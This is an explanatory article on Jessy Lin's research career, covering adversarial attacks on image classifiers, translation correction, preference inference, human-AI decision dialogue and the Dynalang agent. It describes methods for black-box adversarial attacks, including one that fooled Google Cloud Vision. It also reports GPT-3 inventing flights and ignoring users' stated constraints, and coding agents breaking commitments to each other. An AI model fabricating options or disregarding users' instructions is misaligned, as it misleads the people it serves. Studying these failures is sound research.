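# Jessy Lin: education, research and career

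## From MIT to machine translation at Lilt

Jessy Lin is an artificial intelligence researcher and a co-founder of Engram, a company that trains language models on what a particular team or firm knows. She first published on the security of image classifiers, then on machine translation, AI systems that help people make decisions, and models that keep learning after their initial training.

Lin was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) by 2015. In 2018 she published a paper on attacking image classifiers and spent the summer at Google Research in New York. She was still a senior that November, according to MIT News' *I think, therefore I code*, which suggests she graduated in 2019, though her home page gives no year. She also gives no dates for her next job, in research and product at the translation company Lilt, or for the start of her doctorate at the University of California,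 Berkeley, where Anca Dragan and Dan Klein advised her. Her papers with both advisers appear from 2022. Apple (2023) named her one of its Scholars in AI, in the area of human-centred AI, and late in her doctorate she was also a visiting researcher at Meta. AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure* dates the founding of Engram to 2025 and lists Lin as one of six co-founders. Venture Capital Access Online calls her a Berkeley PhD, but the year of that degree is unconfirmed.

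A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, which can then answer questions, write or act through text. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they store what the model has learned. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on new data. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which behaviour that earns more reward becomes more likely. The reward comes from a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes by how much a person, or the designer of an agent, values them.

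### MIT, labsix and a summer at Google

Lin double-majored in philosophy and in electrical engineering and computer science. She took one philosophy class in her first year, later made the subject her minor, and made it a major only in the spring of 2018. She told MIT News that philosophy helped her with questions it shares with AI, such as how the mind works and what a concept is. A class on AI ethics also persuaded her that people in the technology industry should listen to people in other disciplines.

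Her research at MIT had two strands. One was on speech, in the Computational Cognitive Science Group, which aimed to model how people and machines learn. Kelsey Allen and Josh Tenenbaum advised her there. According to one hypothesis, people recognise a word by first saying it silently to themselves, and some computer models imitate this by rebuilding the word's individual sounds. These models capture something of human learning but work poorly on real recordings, while neural networks work well on recordings but need huge amounts of training data. Lin tried to combine the two approaches, partly to understand how very young children learn language. Her list of publications has no paper from this work.

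Lin was also part of labsix, which describes itself as independent and entirely student-run. Researchers already knew that tiny changes to a digital image could make a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) mislabel it. The group began with an argument about a published claim that this hardly mattered for self-driving cars, since a car sees an object from many angles and the errors cancel out. According to MIT News' *Why did my classifier just mistake a turtle for a rifle?*, Andrew Ilyas, Anish Athalye, Logan Engstrom and Lin met in the MIT Student Center and planned to test the claim by 3D-printing turtles that a classifier would label as rifles. It worked, and the press covered it widely. With no professor among the authors, the students published under the name labsix, a play on Course 6, MIT's number for their department.

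Lin's role in the turtle experiment is a little unclear. MIT News counts her among the friends who devised it, and she calls herself a founding member of LabSix, but the group credits the turtle paper to Athalye, Engstrom, Ilyas and Kevin Kwok. Her name is on the next paper.

In the summer of 2018 she joined Google's natural language understanding team and worked on memory, looking for ways a model could keep track of a character from several chapters back. Existing systems kept only the last few phrases. Engram set out to solve a much larger form of the same problem.

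### Attacking a classifier from outside

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) studied targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses the wrong class in advance, in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*. Given an image x, a target class and a bound ε, the attacker must find an image x′ that the classifier puts in the target class, with no pixel value differing from the original by more than ε. In most of their tests, ε was 0.05, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1.

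An attacker who holds the network can calculate which way to push each pixel. Someone outside can only send images in and look at what comes back, and earlier methods for doing that against a large classifier took on the order of millions of queries. Even those methods assumed a generous service, one that reports a probability for every category and never cuts the user off. Commercial systems in 2018 did neither, and the paper defined three limits to match them:

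- The attacker has a restricted number of queries, because each costs time or money.
- The attacker sees scores only for the top few categories, or for just one.
- The attacker sees labels and no scores at all, as in a photo-tagging app.

For the first case, the students estimated the missing calculation by sampling. They read the target class's score with random noise added to the image and again with the same noise subtracted, then averaged over many such pairs to find a direction that raised the score. When only the top scores are visible, this fails at the start because the target class isn't among them and has no score to measure. So they started with a photograph of the target class and gradually blended in the original image while keeping the target label on the list. When no scores were visible, they instead measured how well the label held up under small random disturbances.

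They tested all three on a standard network of the time, InceptionV3, with 1,000 randomly chosen images, or 100 in the hardest setting.

| What the attacker could use | Attacks that reached the chosen label | Median queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All probabilities, with a cap on queries | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label alone | 90% | 2.7 million |

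The last column matters as much as the middle one because queries can cost money. Ilyas and colleagues mention an image-checking service that charged $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500. At that price, a median attack in the first row would cost about $22 and one in the last about $6,500. The attack still worked with the scores hidden, but it needed about 230 times as many queries.

They also tried the attack on a live product, Google Cloud Vision, which returned a varying number of labels with scores that were not probabilities and did not make its full list of categories public. It labelled a picture of skiers "dog", with a score of 91%. This single demonstration, which used a looser bound (0.1), shows that the attack was possible on a commercial system but not how often it would succeed.

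Both the results and the classifiers are now dated. Brendel and colleagues published a similar label-only attack at about the same time. Ilyas and Engstrom kept working on the subject, and by 2019 they and the MIT professor Aleksander Madry had made such attacks several times faster. Lin moved on to other work. When MIT News asked her in 2018 about life after MIT, she spoke of AI that is "increasingly intelligent but interacts with humans better", which became the focus of her next job.

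### Lilt and the correction of human translations

Lilt makes software for professional translators. Lin describes her work there as continual adaptation and human-in-the-loop machine translation, and sums it up as a "Copilot for expert translators". In a human-in-the-loop system, a person and a model work on a task together. Continual adaptation here means that the model adjusts to a translator's choices while the translator works.

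The main paper to come out of Lilt was *Automatic Correction of Human Translations* (2022), by Lin, Geza Kovacs, Aditya Shastry, Joern Wuebker and John DeNero. Researchers had long built automatic post-editing systems, which correct machine translations. The five researchers called for a model that corrects human translations instead, and named the task translation error correction. Translation firms already pay people to do this, since a second linguist usually reviews the first one's work. The researchers told Slator's *Automatic Translation Evaluation* that they wanted to replicate the phrase-level corrections that expert linguists make in that review.

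A post-editing system would need changes to correct human translations well, because people and machines make different errors. Machine translations in the post-editing datasets often read badly, so a model trained on them learns to make clumsy sentences read more smoothly. A professional translator's sentences usually read well already, and their errors are more varied and often smaller, such as typos or terms that depart from the customer's conventions. A model trained on post-editing data will make unnecessary changes to good sentences and may miss these small errors.

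To study such errors, Lin and colleagues released the Aced corpus, a collection of English-to-German translations for three companies. It contains marketing text for Asics and technical text for Emerson and DigitalOcean. Each entry includes the English source, the translator's German, and the corrected German.

Here is an invented entry, simpler than most real ones. The English is "You can return the shoes within 30 days." The translator writes "Sie können die Schue innerhalb von 20 Tagen zurückgeben." Any spelling checker would catch "Schue", which should be "Schuhe". But "20" should be "30", and a checker that reads only the German can't detect that, because "20 Tagen" is also correct German. So the model has to read both the source and the draft. It then writes out the whole German sentence again, ideally changing only those two words.

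The score compares the model's edits with the reviewer's. Precision is the share of the model's edits that match the reviewer's, recall is the share of the reviewer's edits that the model found, and an F-score combines them, in its simplest form as 2PR/(P + R). If the model fixes only "Schue", one of the reviewer's two edits, precision is 1, recall is ½, and the F-score is 0.67. If it also replaces "zurückgeben" with an unnecessary synonym, precision drops to ½ and the F-score to 0.5, even if the synonym is fine.

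Real corrections are scarce because each one requires two professionals. Lin and her co-authors therefore made artificial ones for pre-training, the first and larger stage of training. They took good translations, added errors modelled on those that people make, and trained the model to restore the originals. This raised the F-score by as much as 5.1 points, though that was the largest gain reported and not necessarily a typical one.

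A higher F-score doesn't guarantee that a system helps people at work, so the authors also had nine professional editors revise translations with and without its suggestions. The revised translations were of significantly higher quality when the editors had the suggestions. The group was small, though, and the corpus covers only one language pair. The authors expected, but had not shown, that the method would carry over to other languages.

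The paper appeared in July 2022 at NAACL, a leading conference on language processing, where it won the award for best new resource and shared the award for best new task (NAACL, 2022). The paper's official record also lists an honourable mention for its contribution to that year's special theme, human-centred language processing.

### The essay on human-AI interaction

Lin had already explained the reasoning behind this kind of system in *Rethinking human-AI interaction*, a long essay for general readers. The essay is undated but very likely from 2020. In *Rethinking hybrid human-AI systems*, a short forerunner written for a writing fellowship, Lin treats 2020 as the present and promises the long version within a few months.

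In *Rethinking human-AI interaction*, Lin starts with the punch-card era, when programmers handed in a deck of cards and came back the next day for the printout. To change that, people such as J.C.R. Licklider, an early advocate of interactive computing, had to imagine other ways of using a computer, because faster machines alone were not enough. Lin thought machine learning was at the same stage in 2020, with labelled examples in place of punch cards.

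Lin criticizes an arrangement she calls "humans-as-backup", in which the machine makes a first attempt and a person takes over when it fails. Companies like it because each failure provides a new training example, so the human should eventually become unnecessary. Lin objects that this often never happens. As a model improves, its remaining errors become rarer and more expensive to collect, so the temporary arrangement becomes permanent. She cites Starsky Robotics, a self-driving truck company that had just closed and whose founder blamed this pattern. Meanwhile, the person is stuck in a job designed around the machine. Drivers using automation brake up to 1.5 seconds later than drivers in manual control, and may need up to 25 seconds to respond if they are doing something else.

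Translation is Lin's main example, and it leads to the first of her three proposals, which is to change the loop. In post-editing, the machine writes a draft and the translator corrects it. She borrows an example from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, a German passage by Karl Sigmund about a time when women scientists were out of the question for university posts. In 2018, Google Translate missed the feminine ending and produced "scientists did not question anyway". An editor has to retranslate that from scratch. Lin argues that even a usable draft influences the phrasing of the final translation. In her alternative, which is the one Lilt sells, the translator begins the sentence, the machine suggests a continuation, and the translator either accepts it or types something else, which changes the suggestion. This lets the translator get through routine phrases quickly while still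 working out the hard ones personally. It also produces better data, because translators reveal a preference when they deliberately choose a different word from the one suggested.

Lin's argument is stronger than her evidence from translation, which consists of Hofstadter's passage and a physicist's complaint from 1965 that editing machine output took as long as translating. She grants that post-editing may be faster and cheaper. She also has a measured result from a neighbouring field, software for problems such as scheduling and routing, where unguided search took over an hour on average to match ten minutes of search guided by a person.

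Changing the inputs means letting people tell a machine what they want in some form other than labelled examples. A pathologist searching for similar cases may care about cell shape one day and inflammation the next, and no single similarity ranking serves both. SMILY, a research tool Lin describes, has sliders for such concepts. Another, Snorkel, accepts rough rules. To filter spam comments, for example, a user can write "mentions 'my channel'" as a sign of spam and add a few more rules, which may contradict one another. The software then weighs the rules statistically to label thousands of comments.

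Changing the outputs means asking for something other than an answer. Lin's example is the AI Economist, a simulated economy in which software agents learn to work, trade and dodge taxes through reinforcement learning, while another learner adjusts the tax rates. She wanted policymakers to experiment in the simulation rather than adopt the tax schedule it produced. They could see what failed, and perhaps discover that they had been pursuing the wrong goal.

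Lin does accept full automation, and using humans as backup until it is reached, under three conditions. The system must already be close to the reliability the job needs. The stated objective must cover the whole problem, as it does in cooling a data centre. And the task must be one that machines should be responsible for, which she doubts is true of hiring or prison sentencing, however accurate the predictions.

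She thought most applications failed at least one of these. Only the first depends on how good the models are, and that part of the essay is dated because machine translation is now far better than the output she quotes, and many tasks that were out of reach in 2020 now pass. The other two have not changed in the same way. A more capable model still optimises whatever objective it is given, and Lin suspected that the hard part was "figuring out what objective we want in the first place". She went on to research that problem at Berkeley.

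## Berkeley research on what people want and how to help them decide

Lin began her doctorate in autumn 2020, according to the *Our People* page of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a Berkeley group that works on aligning AI systems with human interests. The page lists her among the center's graduate students. She was also a member of Berkeley AI Research (BAIR), the university's larger AI lab.

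Lin's two advisers, Anca Dragan and Dan Klein, came from different fields. Dragan has a doctorate in robotics and runs the InterACT Lab, which designs robots that take account of the people they work with. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, one of Dragan's earlier students at CHAI, had worked with her and others on how a robot could learn a person's values while cooperating with that person. Klein works on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. His students in the Berkeley NLP Group included Nicholas Tomlin, who became Lin's co-author.

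An Apple fellowship supported Lin's research from 2023. Apple gave its first group of scholars two years of funding for research and travel, a mentor at the company and the chance of an internship. The terms for Lin's group were probably similar.

Lin appears to have finished her PhD in 2026. A copy of her home page archived that February still describes her as a final-year student, but ODBMS.org's list of Berkeley theses, *Ph.D. Dissertations* (2026), includes hers, *Collaborative Language Agents*.

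The thesis title fits the aim on her home page, where Lin writes that people often don't know exactly what they want or how they want it done, so a person and an AI system have to work it out together. Two of her Berkeley papers address parts of this problem. One is about how a system can learn someone's preferences from ordinary requests, and the other is about how it can help when neither the person nor the system knows enough to decide alone.

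### Learning preferences from a request

Suppose a customer tells a booking assistant, "I'd like the JetBlue flight." A system that only follows instructions books the flight and learns nothing for next time. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a person's choice to infer a reward function that would explain it. But if the JetBlue flight is also the most expensive one, the choice is equally good evidence that the customer likes JetBlue and that the customer likes expensive flights.

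Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, used the wording as further evidence. The customer said "the JetBlue flight" and not "the expensive flight", which suggests that the airline is what matters. Their model assumes that people choose words for two reasons, to get the right flight now and to tell the assistant something it can use later:

P(u | θ, M) = α · P_action(u | θ, M) + (1 − α) · P_reward(u | θ)

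Here u is what the customer says, M is the set of flights on offer, and θ is the customer's preferences. θ has one weight for each feature of a flight, such as price or number of stops. A flight's reward is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight.

P_action is the probability that a customer with preferences θ would say u to get the best flight available. The model finds the flight that best fits θ, then estimates how likely the customer would be to use u to refer to it. P_reward is the probability that the same customer would say u to describe their tastes, whatever flights are on offer. The number α sets the balance between the two, and the researchers fixed it at 0.5.

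The assistant has to reason in the other direction, from words to preferences, and does so with Bayes' rule:

P(θ | u, M) ∝ P(u | θ, M) · P(θ)

A set of preferences becomes more probable if someone who held it would have been likely to say what the customer said. The updated probabilities then become the starting point, P(θ), for the next request.

In an invented example, far smaller than the real problem, a customer takes two trips and says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" both times.

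| Airline | Price, first trip | Price, second trip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JetBlue | $400 | $150 |
| Delta | $250 | $300 |
| American | $180 | $220 |

Assume that there are only three kinds of customer, all equally common. One cares only about flying JetBlue, one likes expensive flights, and one likes cheap flights. With made-up values for the two probabilities, the first request works out like this:

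| The customer likes | P_action | P_reward | Average of the two | Probability after the request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JetBlue | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 63% |
| Expensive flights | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 31% |
| Cheap flights | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 6% |

The first two customers would both want the $400 JetBlue flight, so P_action is the same for them. A system that used only the choice would assign each a 50% probability. P_reward distinguishes them, because someone who likes expensive flights would rarely express that by naming JetBlue.

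On the second trip JetBlue is the cheapest. A customer who likes expensive flights would now want Delta, so their P_action falls to zero. The one who likes cheap flights would want JetBlue, so theirs rises to 0.4. The averages become 0.5, 0.05 and 0.25. Multiplying these by the probabilities from the first trip and rescaling the results to add up to 100% gives JetBlue about 91% and the other two under 5% each.

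To test the model on real language, the researchers paired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to play a booking game called FlightPref. One player, the customer, received a secret set of preferences over eight features. The other played the assistant. In the first round, both saw three flights, and the customer described the one they wanted. In each later round, the assistant could either guess the best of three new flights or ask for another description. A correct guess earned 25 points, a wrong guess lost 100 and asking lost 20, so the customer had an incentive to say things that would still be useful in later rounds.

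The 813 games produced 2,568 utterances. Some customers only identified a flight ("i like the flight that is $64"), and others tried to list everything they cared about. Many did a bit of both, as in "one stop that is short".

The researchers then put their model in the assistant's place. After each utterance, they tested its estimate of the customer's preferences on 1,000 new sets of three flights, counting how often it picked the flight that the true preferences ranked first. Guessing would score 33%. The model scored 52.8% using only the flight the customer wanted, as earlier work had done, 57.8% using only the words as a description of preferences, and 59.1% using both.

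Most of the improvement came from reading the words as evidence about preferences. Combining the two sources added a small but statistically significant 1.3 points. The words helped most early in a game, because people tend to mention whatever they feel most strongly about. The balance then shifted, because people kept mentioning the same things, while each new choice of flight also gave evidence about the features they left out.

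For comparison, a model with three of the eight preferences exactly right and no information about the rest would score about 60%. That accuracy is useful for an assistant that can ask when unsure, but too low for one that books flights without checking. Some of the errors came from an earlier step, where the component that matched words to flights was right only 74% of the time. Others came from the fixed value of α. "I like the cheap JetBlue flight" might express a love of JetBlue, or it might just be the easiest way to identify a cheap flight. When Lin and colleagues let the system use whichever source of evidence worked better in each round, which a real assistant couldn't determine, accuracy rose to 62.9%.

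The test was also easier than real life in some ways. The researchers evaluated the model on the 91 highest-scoring games, in which the players had understood each other best. They had also given the customers their preferences as fixed numbers that add up, while real customers may not have worked out how much an extra stop matters to them. But real preferences are less random than the invented ones, so a system could start by assuming that most people like cheap flights.

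The model could only interpret what the customer said. The researchers suggested that a later system might use its uncertainty to decide what to ask. Asking questions became a large part of Lin's next project on helping people.

### Making a decision together

Lin, Tomlin and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human-AI Collaboration*, studied decisions for which an AI assistant and its user each have part of the information. A travel assistant, for example, can search thousands of flights and hotels, far more than the user could compare, but it doesn't have the user's preferences, such as a dislike of early mornings. Sharing everything would take too long, so the two have to work out which facts could change the decision.

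Jacob Andreas and Jason Eisner, then at Microsoft Semantic Machines, were the other authors, and the paper appeared in the journal *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in 2024. It defines the goal as the value of the final decision minus a penalty for the messages needed to reach it. In most earlier work on task-oriented dialogue, researchers checked only whether the system completed the user's task. A graded score can also distinguish a good itinerary from a merely acceptable one.

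The researchers built three tasks as games that a computer can generate and score.

| Task | Who knows what | The decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assignment | Two conference organisers each see about 40% of a table showing how well eight reviewers suit eight papers | Give each paper one reviewer |
| Planning | The assistant knows a city's sights, prices and distances; the user knows their own tastes and budget | Choose three places to visit |
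| Mediation | The assistant sees two travellers' flight options and work calendars; only the travellers know their personal calendars and which events matter most | Choose a flight for each, arriving at about the same time |

Some of the rules stop players from taking shortcuts. In Assignment, the game multiplies each player's numbers by a different secret constant, so the players can't compare them by reading them out. They have to say things like "Alice is a much better choice than Bob". In Mediation, the two travellers can't talk to each other, and the assistant has to decide whom to ask and when.

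Planning is meant to allow for people who can't fully state their preferences. The user sees only rough descriptions of their tastes, such as a mild liking for outdoor seating. But whenever the assistant proposes an itinerary, the user sees its score and what raised or lowered it. The researchers included this feedback because people often know how they feel about a plan once they see it, even if they couldn't have described what they wanted.

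In Planning and Mediation, a score of 1 means the best possible decision and 0 means the worst. In Assignment, the researchers compared the players' choice with the best one they could have made by pooling their information.

In 409 conversations, pairs of people averaged about 90% of the maximum in Assignment and Planning and close to 100% in Mediation, typically in a little over eight minutes. The researchers then gave the assistant's role to a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, with one or two human conversations as examples. Thirteen people had 77 conversations with it. These conversations were longer than those between people but led to worse decisions. The true gap in length may have been larger, because GPT-3 often kept making much the same proposal and the researchers told participants who got stuck to accept the best offer they could get.

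Human and AI assistants asked questions, shared information and made proposals in roughly similar proportions, so the mix of messages was not the problem. But GPT-3 asked questions like "Do you have any other preferences?", while people asked questions that ruled options out. GPT-3 also invented flights, ignored users who repeatedly said they couldn't travel on Friday, and agreed to one plan before proposing another. In Mediation, it sometimes made a proposal after consulting only one of the travellers.

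GPT-3's poor questions were only part of the problem. In another test, the researchers gave it an entire conversation between two people, without the final proposal, and asked it to supply one. Even with all the information the pair had exchanged, it made much worse proposals than they had in Planning, and it failed at Assignment, which required finding the best overall match between eight reviewers and eight papers.

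That second weakness matters much less now. Matching reviewers to papers is a standard optimisation problem once the numbers are known, and a current model can write and run a program to solve it. Lin and colleagues expected such tools to help a great deal. But the assistant still has to ask about preferences, because an optimisation program cannot supply them.

Later evaluations, which used different tasks, suggest that working with people is still hard for AI systems. *Scaling Collaborative Effort with Agents* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined how much more useful an agent becomes as its user puts in more effort. It found that leading agents often did poorly over several turns of conversation, and concluded that they lacked the ability to keep users engaged and help them understand the work.

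Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents that had to coordinate with each other. Under the same conditions, pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks, while the agents solved only three. The agents sent vague, badly timed and inaccurate messages, and they broke their commitments even when communication was good. GPT-3 had failed in much the same way with its travellers, although coordinating with another agent isn't quite the same as helping a person.

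### Using a model in place of the user

Testing an assistant on people is slow and expensive, and Lin and Tomlin's participants found it frustrating. So they and their co-authors also tried a user simulator, a model that plays the human user. They had GPT-3 take both roles on the same problems the human pairs had solved. GPT-3 paired with itself scored lower than people working with GPT-3 and had longer conversations.

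The assistant was the same in both tests, so the difference came from the user's side. Lin and colleagues suggested that people compensated for the assistant's failures by volunteering information it should have asked for and steering the conversation back on course. The simulator didn't do this as well, so the assistant did worse with it than with real people.

They tried to bring the simulation closer to real use by starting it partway through a conversation between two people. GPT-3 received the first half or three-quarters of the conversation, then played both roles to the end. In Planning, longer human openings led to better final decisions. In Mediation the length made no difference, and in Assignment the results were poor at either length. This is an easy way to test whether a model can build on what people have already agreed on, but the people in the transcript can't react to anything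 the model does next.

Lin and Tomlin returned to user simulators in 2025 posts. By then the issue extended beyond testing, because developers can also use simulators to train assistants. Reinforcement learning may need many thousands of conversations, far more than a team could easily hold with volunteers. An assistant trained this way learns whatever earns reward with the simulator, including habits that would fail with a person.

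A more capable simulator doesn't necessarily solve this, because it may be too helpful. Suppose a model plays a traveller, and its instructions list all the traveller's preferences. If the assistant asks, "Do you have any other preferences?", the model can recite the rest of the list. A real traveller might answer "not really" and then reject the first itinerary because of a long layover. Training with this simulator would therefore reward the same vague question that made GPT-3 a poor assistant, and would do little to teach the assistant to show people options and watch how they react.

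Tutoring raises a similar difficulty. A model playing a child who can't add fractions can actually add them. It can make mistakes on request, but it may then respond as if it understood after a single clear explanation, because the explanation matches information it already has. A real child may misread the explanation, lose interest, or say "I get it" to make the lesson stop. A tutor trained on the simulated child could get a perfect score for explanations that leave a real child as confused as before.

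## Berkeley research on agents that learn from language

Lin's booking assistant treated a request as evidence of what a customer wants. But much of what people tell each other isn't a request. A household robot should also be able to use statements like "we're out of milk" or "I already vacuumed the living room". In 2023, most agents that took in language while acting in a physical or simulated world could only follow instructions.

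*Learning to Model the World With Language* (2023) proposed a single way to learn from all these kinds of sentences and introduced an agent called Dynalang to test it. Lin was the first author, and her co-authors were Yuqing Du, Olivia Watkins, Danijar Hafner, Pieter Abbeel and her two advisers. They gave an oral presentation on it in 2024 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. According to Lin's home page, only the top 1.5% of papers earned one.

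### Why instructions are the easy case

The usual method was to train a policy, a network that maps an image and some text to an action, with reward as the only feedback. This works for "pick up the blue block", because the sentence nearly specifies the action. But the right response to "I put the bowls away" depends on what the robot is doing. If it is cleaning up, it should move on to the next chore, but if it is serving dinner, it should get the bowls. A policy that learns only from reward will struggle to learn how the sentence relates to the right action.

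But in both cases the sentence means that whoever opens the cabinet will see bowls. So Lin and her co-authors trained their agent to use language to predict what comes next. "Wrenches can be used to tighten nuts" helps it predict what an action will do. Even an instruction helps with prediction, because "get the bottle" implies that picking up the bottle will bring a reward. Nobody has to label what the sentences mean, since the agent can check its predictions against what it then observes.

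### How Dynalang works

A world model is a learned model that predicts what an agent will observe next and what reward it will receive. Dynalang's world model extends DreamerV3, an earlier agent that Hafner developed with others.

At each time step t, the agent receives one video frame, xₜ, and one token, lₜ, which is a word or part of a word. A sentence therefore takes several steps to arrive, and the agent can keep moving in the meantime. The frame and the token don't have to be about the same thing. The world model then has three jobs:

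1. The encoder compresses the frame and the token into a short code: zₜ ~ enc(xₜ, lₜ, hₜ). Here hₜ is a running memory of everything so far.
2. The sequence model updates the memory and predicts the code before the agent sees the new frame: ẑₜ, hₜ = seq(zₜ₋₁, hₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), where aₜ₋₁ is the agent's last action.
3. The decoder uses the code and the memory to reconstruct the frame and the token, and to estimate the reward rₜ and whether the episode continues, cₜ.

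Training adjusts all three together to make one total error as small as possible:

L = L_image + L_text + L_reward + L_continue + L_reg + L_pred

| Term | Formula | What it penalises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L_image | ‖x̂ₜ − xₜ‖² | Errors in the reconstructed frame |
| L_text | cross-entropy(l̂ₜ, lₜ) | Giving the actual token a low probability |
| L_reward | cross-entropy(r̂ₜ, rₜ) | Errors in the estimated reward |
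| L_continue | cross-entropy(ĉₜ, cₜ) | Errors about whether the episode continues |
| L_reg | 0.1 · max(1, KL[zₜ ‖ sg(ẑₜ)]) | Codes that are hard to predict |
| L_pred | 0.5 · max(1, KL[sg(zₜ) ‖ ẑₜ]) | Wrong predictions of the next code |

The first four terms make the code keep the information that matters. The last two measure the gap between the code the agent predicted and the one it got, using KL, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Training holds the side marked sg fixed, so L_pred moves the prediction towards the code, while L_reg, with a fifth of the weight, moves the code towards the prediction. Once the gap is below 1, neither term has any further effect.

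The agent learns to act entirely inside this model. Starting from a moment in its stored experience, a policy network called the actor picks an action, the world model predicts the next code and the reward, and the two continue for 15 imagined steps. A second network, the critic, estimates V, the reward still to come from each point. The return from an imagined step is

Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)Vₜ₊₁ + λRₜ₊₁]

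The discount γ gives later rewards less weight, and λ sets how much weight the imagined rewards get relative to the critic's estimate. If Rₜ is higher than the critic's estimate, training makes the action more likely. In the real environment, the actor chooses each action based on the current code and memory, with no further planning.

### One hint, from words to action

Lin and colleagues use the hint "the bottle is in the living room" to show the model's predictions. The agent receives the words one at a time while it walks around. They mean nothing to an untrained agent, so it fails to predict a bottle that later appears in the living room, and the error raises L_pred. A memory that retains "bottle" and "living room" reduces this error, so training favours it over many episodes. In the same way, the agent learns to expect a reward for picking up the bottle after it reads "get the bottle".

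When the agent imagines futures from this memory, going to the living room leads to a reward, so the actor learns to go there. In a new episode, the hint changes the memory, which leads the actor to choose a different action.

The researchers could check part of this by turning the model's predictions back into pictures. In one run, the model predicted that the agent would find the bottle in the last corner of the living room. In another, the agent read that the papers and the bottle were both in that room, and its task was to get the papers. The model generated different futures, some with the papers on the table and some with the bottle there, and predicted a reward only for picking up the papers.

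### What the tests found

The main baselines were IMPALA and R2D2, two established reinforcement learning agents that have no world model. They received the same images and text as Dynalang.

| Environment | Language | Task | Result for Dynalang |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HomeGrid | Instructions and hints | 38 household chores in a simple grid | Every type of hint raised its score |
| Messenger | A manual for each game | Carry a message and avoid enemies | Beat all baselines; the only one to make real progress on the hardest stage |
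| VLN-CE | 10,819 written directions | Find the way through 3D scans of real homes | Beat R2D2, but not competitive with the best specialised systems |
| LangRoom | Questions about colours | Find an object and name its colour | Learned to go and look before answering |

Lin and colleagues built HomeGrid because standard tests offered little language beyond instructions. The agent sees only the nine squares around it and has 100 steps to finish as many chores as it can. Only one of three actions opens each bin, and a wrong one jams it. The correct action changes from episode to episode. A hint might give the correct action or an object's location, or tell an agent that is moving away from its goal "no, turn around". The agent could discover all this without hints, which only save it time.

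R2D2 learned to use instructions and corrections, which are closely tied to reward, but its score fell as the language became more varied. IMPALA hardly learned the task. The researchers expected this of agents that map words directly to actions.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Dynalang had 281 million weights in HomeGrid, while R2D2 had 27 million and IMPALA had 10 million. Enlarging the baselines to as many as 37 million weights didn't help, but they were still much smaller than Dynalang. A more convincing test kept DreamerV3 and changed only how it received language. Dynalang beat six alternatives, including one in which the actor received the words and the world model received only the images. However, that test used only the easiest stage of Messenger, and the researchers repeated most of their training runs only two or three times.

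The largest gap in the evidence is in the results on Messenger. A manual might explain that a plane flying away from the agent carries the message, a researcher who stands still is the goal, and a ferry chasing the agent is an enemy. The roles change from game to game, so the agent has to read the manual. But the first version of *Learning to Model the World with Language* explains that the agents were scored on the training games, not on the ones the benchmark holds back.

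Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions*, ran the missing test of Dynalang on unseen games and found that its policy failed. They blamed the lack of an explicit step for matching sentences to things on the screen. Their own agent, also based on DreamerV3, compares each sentence with each object and its movement, and it generalised better in several settings. So Dynalang had learned to use the manuals of games it practised on, but not those of new games, where a manual is most useful.

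The navigation scores were also for directions from the training set. LangRoom was a small proof of concept for speech, with a vocabulary of 15 tokens. When the researchers raised that to 10,000, the agent learned nothing until they also rewarded it for staying close to its world model's predictions of the next word.

The world model can also learn from text alone, with the images and actions set to zero. Lin and colleagues tried this on the second stage of Messenger, where an agent that starts with no knowledge of words struggles. Training the agent on game manuals beforehand closed much of the performance gap between it and an agent that used word representations from T5, an existing language model. Training it on TinyStories, two million short stories written by GPT-4, made it outperform the T5 agent, even though the stories are unrelated to the game.

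The pre-trained model generated poor text. When prompted to continue a story in which Tom kicks his ball high into the air, it produced "the sky and ity it." Lin and her colleagues acknowledged this weakness. They also warned that the model's type of memory might be hard to train over very long tasks, and that taking in one token per frame could make sequences too long to learn from efficiently.

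### World models since Dynalang

*World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, credits Dynalang with the idea of treating language understanding and future prediction as one training objective. *Teaching Embodied Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) uses HomeGrid and supplements its original hints about what lies ahead with comments on what the agent has just done.

Most later work started from a different kind of model. In their ICML talk, Lin and colleagues had described a choice between language models, which understood language but didn't learn from experience, and reinforcement learning agents, which learned from experience but had only a basic grasp of language. Developers now routinely train large language models by reinforcement learning, so the two options are less distinct. Many of the resulting agents work in software, where they can observe their environment as text.

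*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) trains a language model to predict the results of its own actions, such as the error message after it enters an invalid date on a website. The model then uses the same weights to choose its actions. Dynalang had used a world model to make predictions and a separate actor to choose actions.

Alibaba's Qwen team tried both designs on a far larger scale in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026). They trained language models to predict what a computer would show next, using more than 10 million records of agents operating terminals, browsers, phones and other software. They used such a model as a simulator to train agents in thousands of imitation environments, which improved the agents more than training in real environments alone. One reason is that the team could specify the conditions to simulate, such as a machine with only 2 GB of free disk space, on which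 an installation fails halfway. Training a model to predict first and act afterwards also improved its results on seven agent benchmarks.

Qwen-AgentWorld follows much the same plan as Dynalang, learning to predict and then practising on the predictions, but it reads phone and computer screens as text descriptions instead of images. Lin and her co-authors had objected in 2023 that text conveys too little of what an agent sees. This limitation matters less for a web page than for a physical space such as a kitchen.

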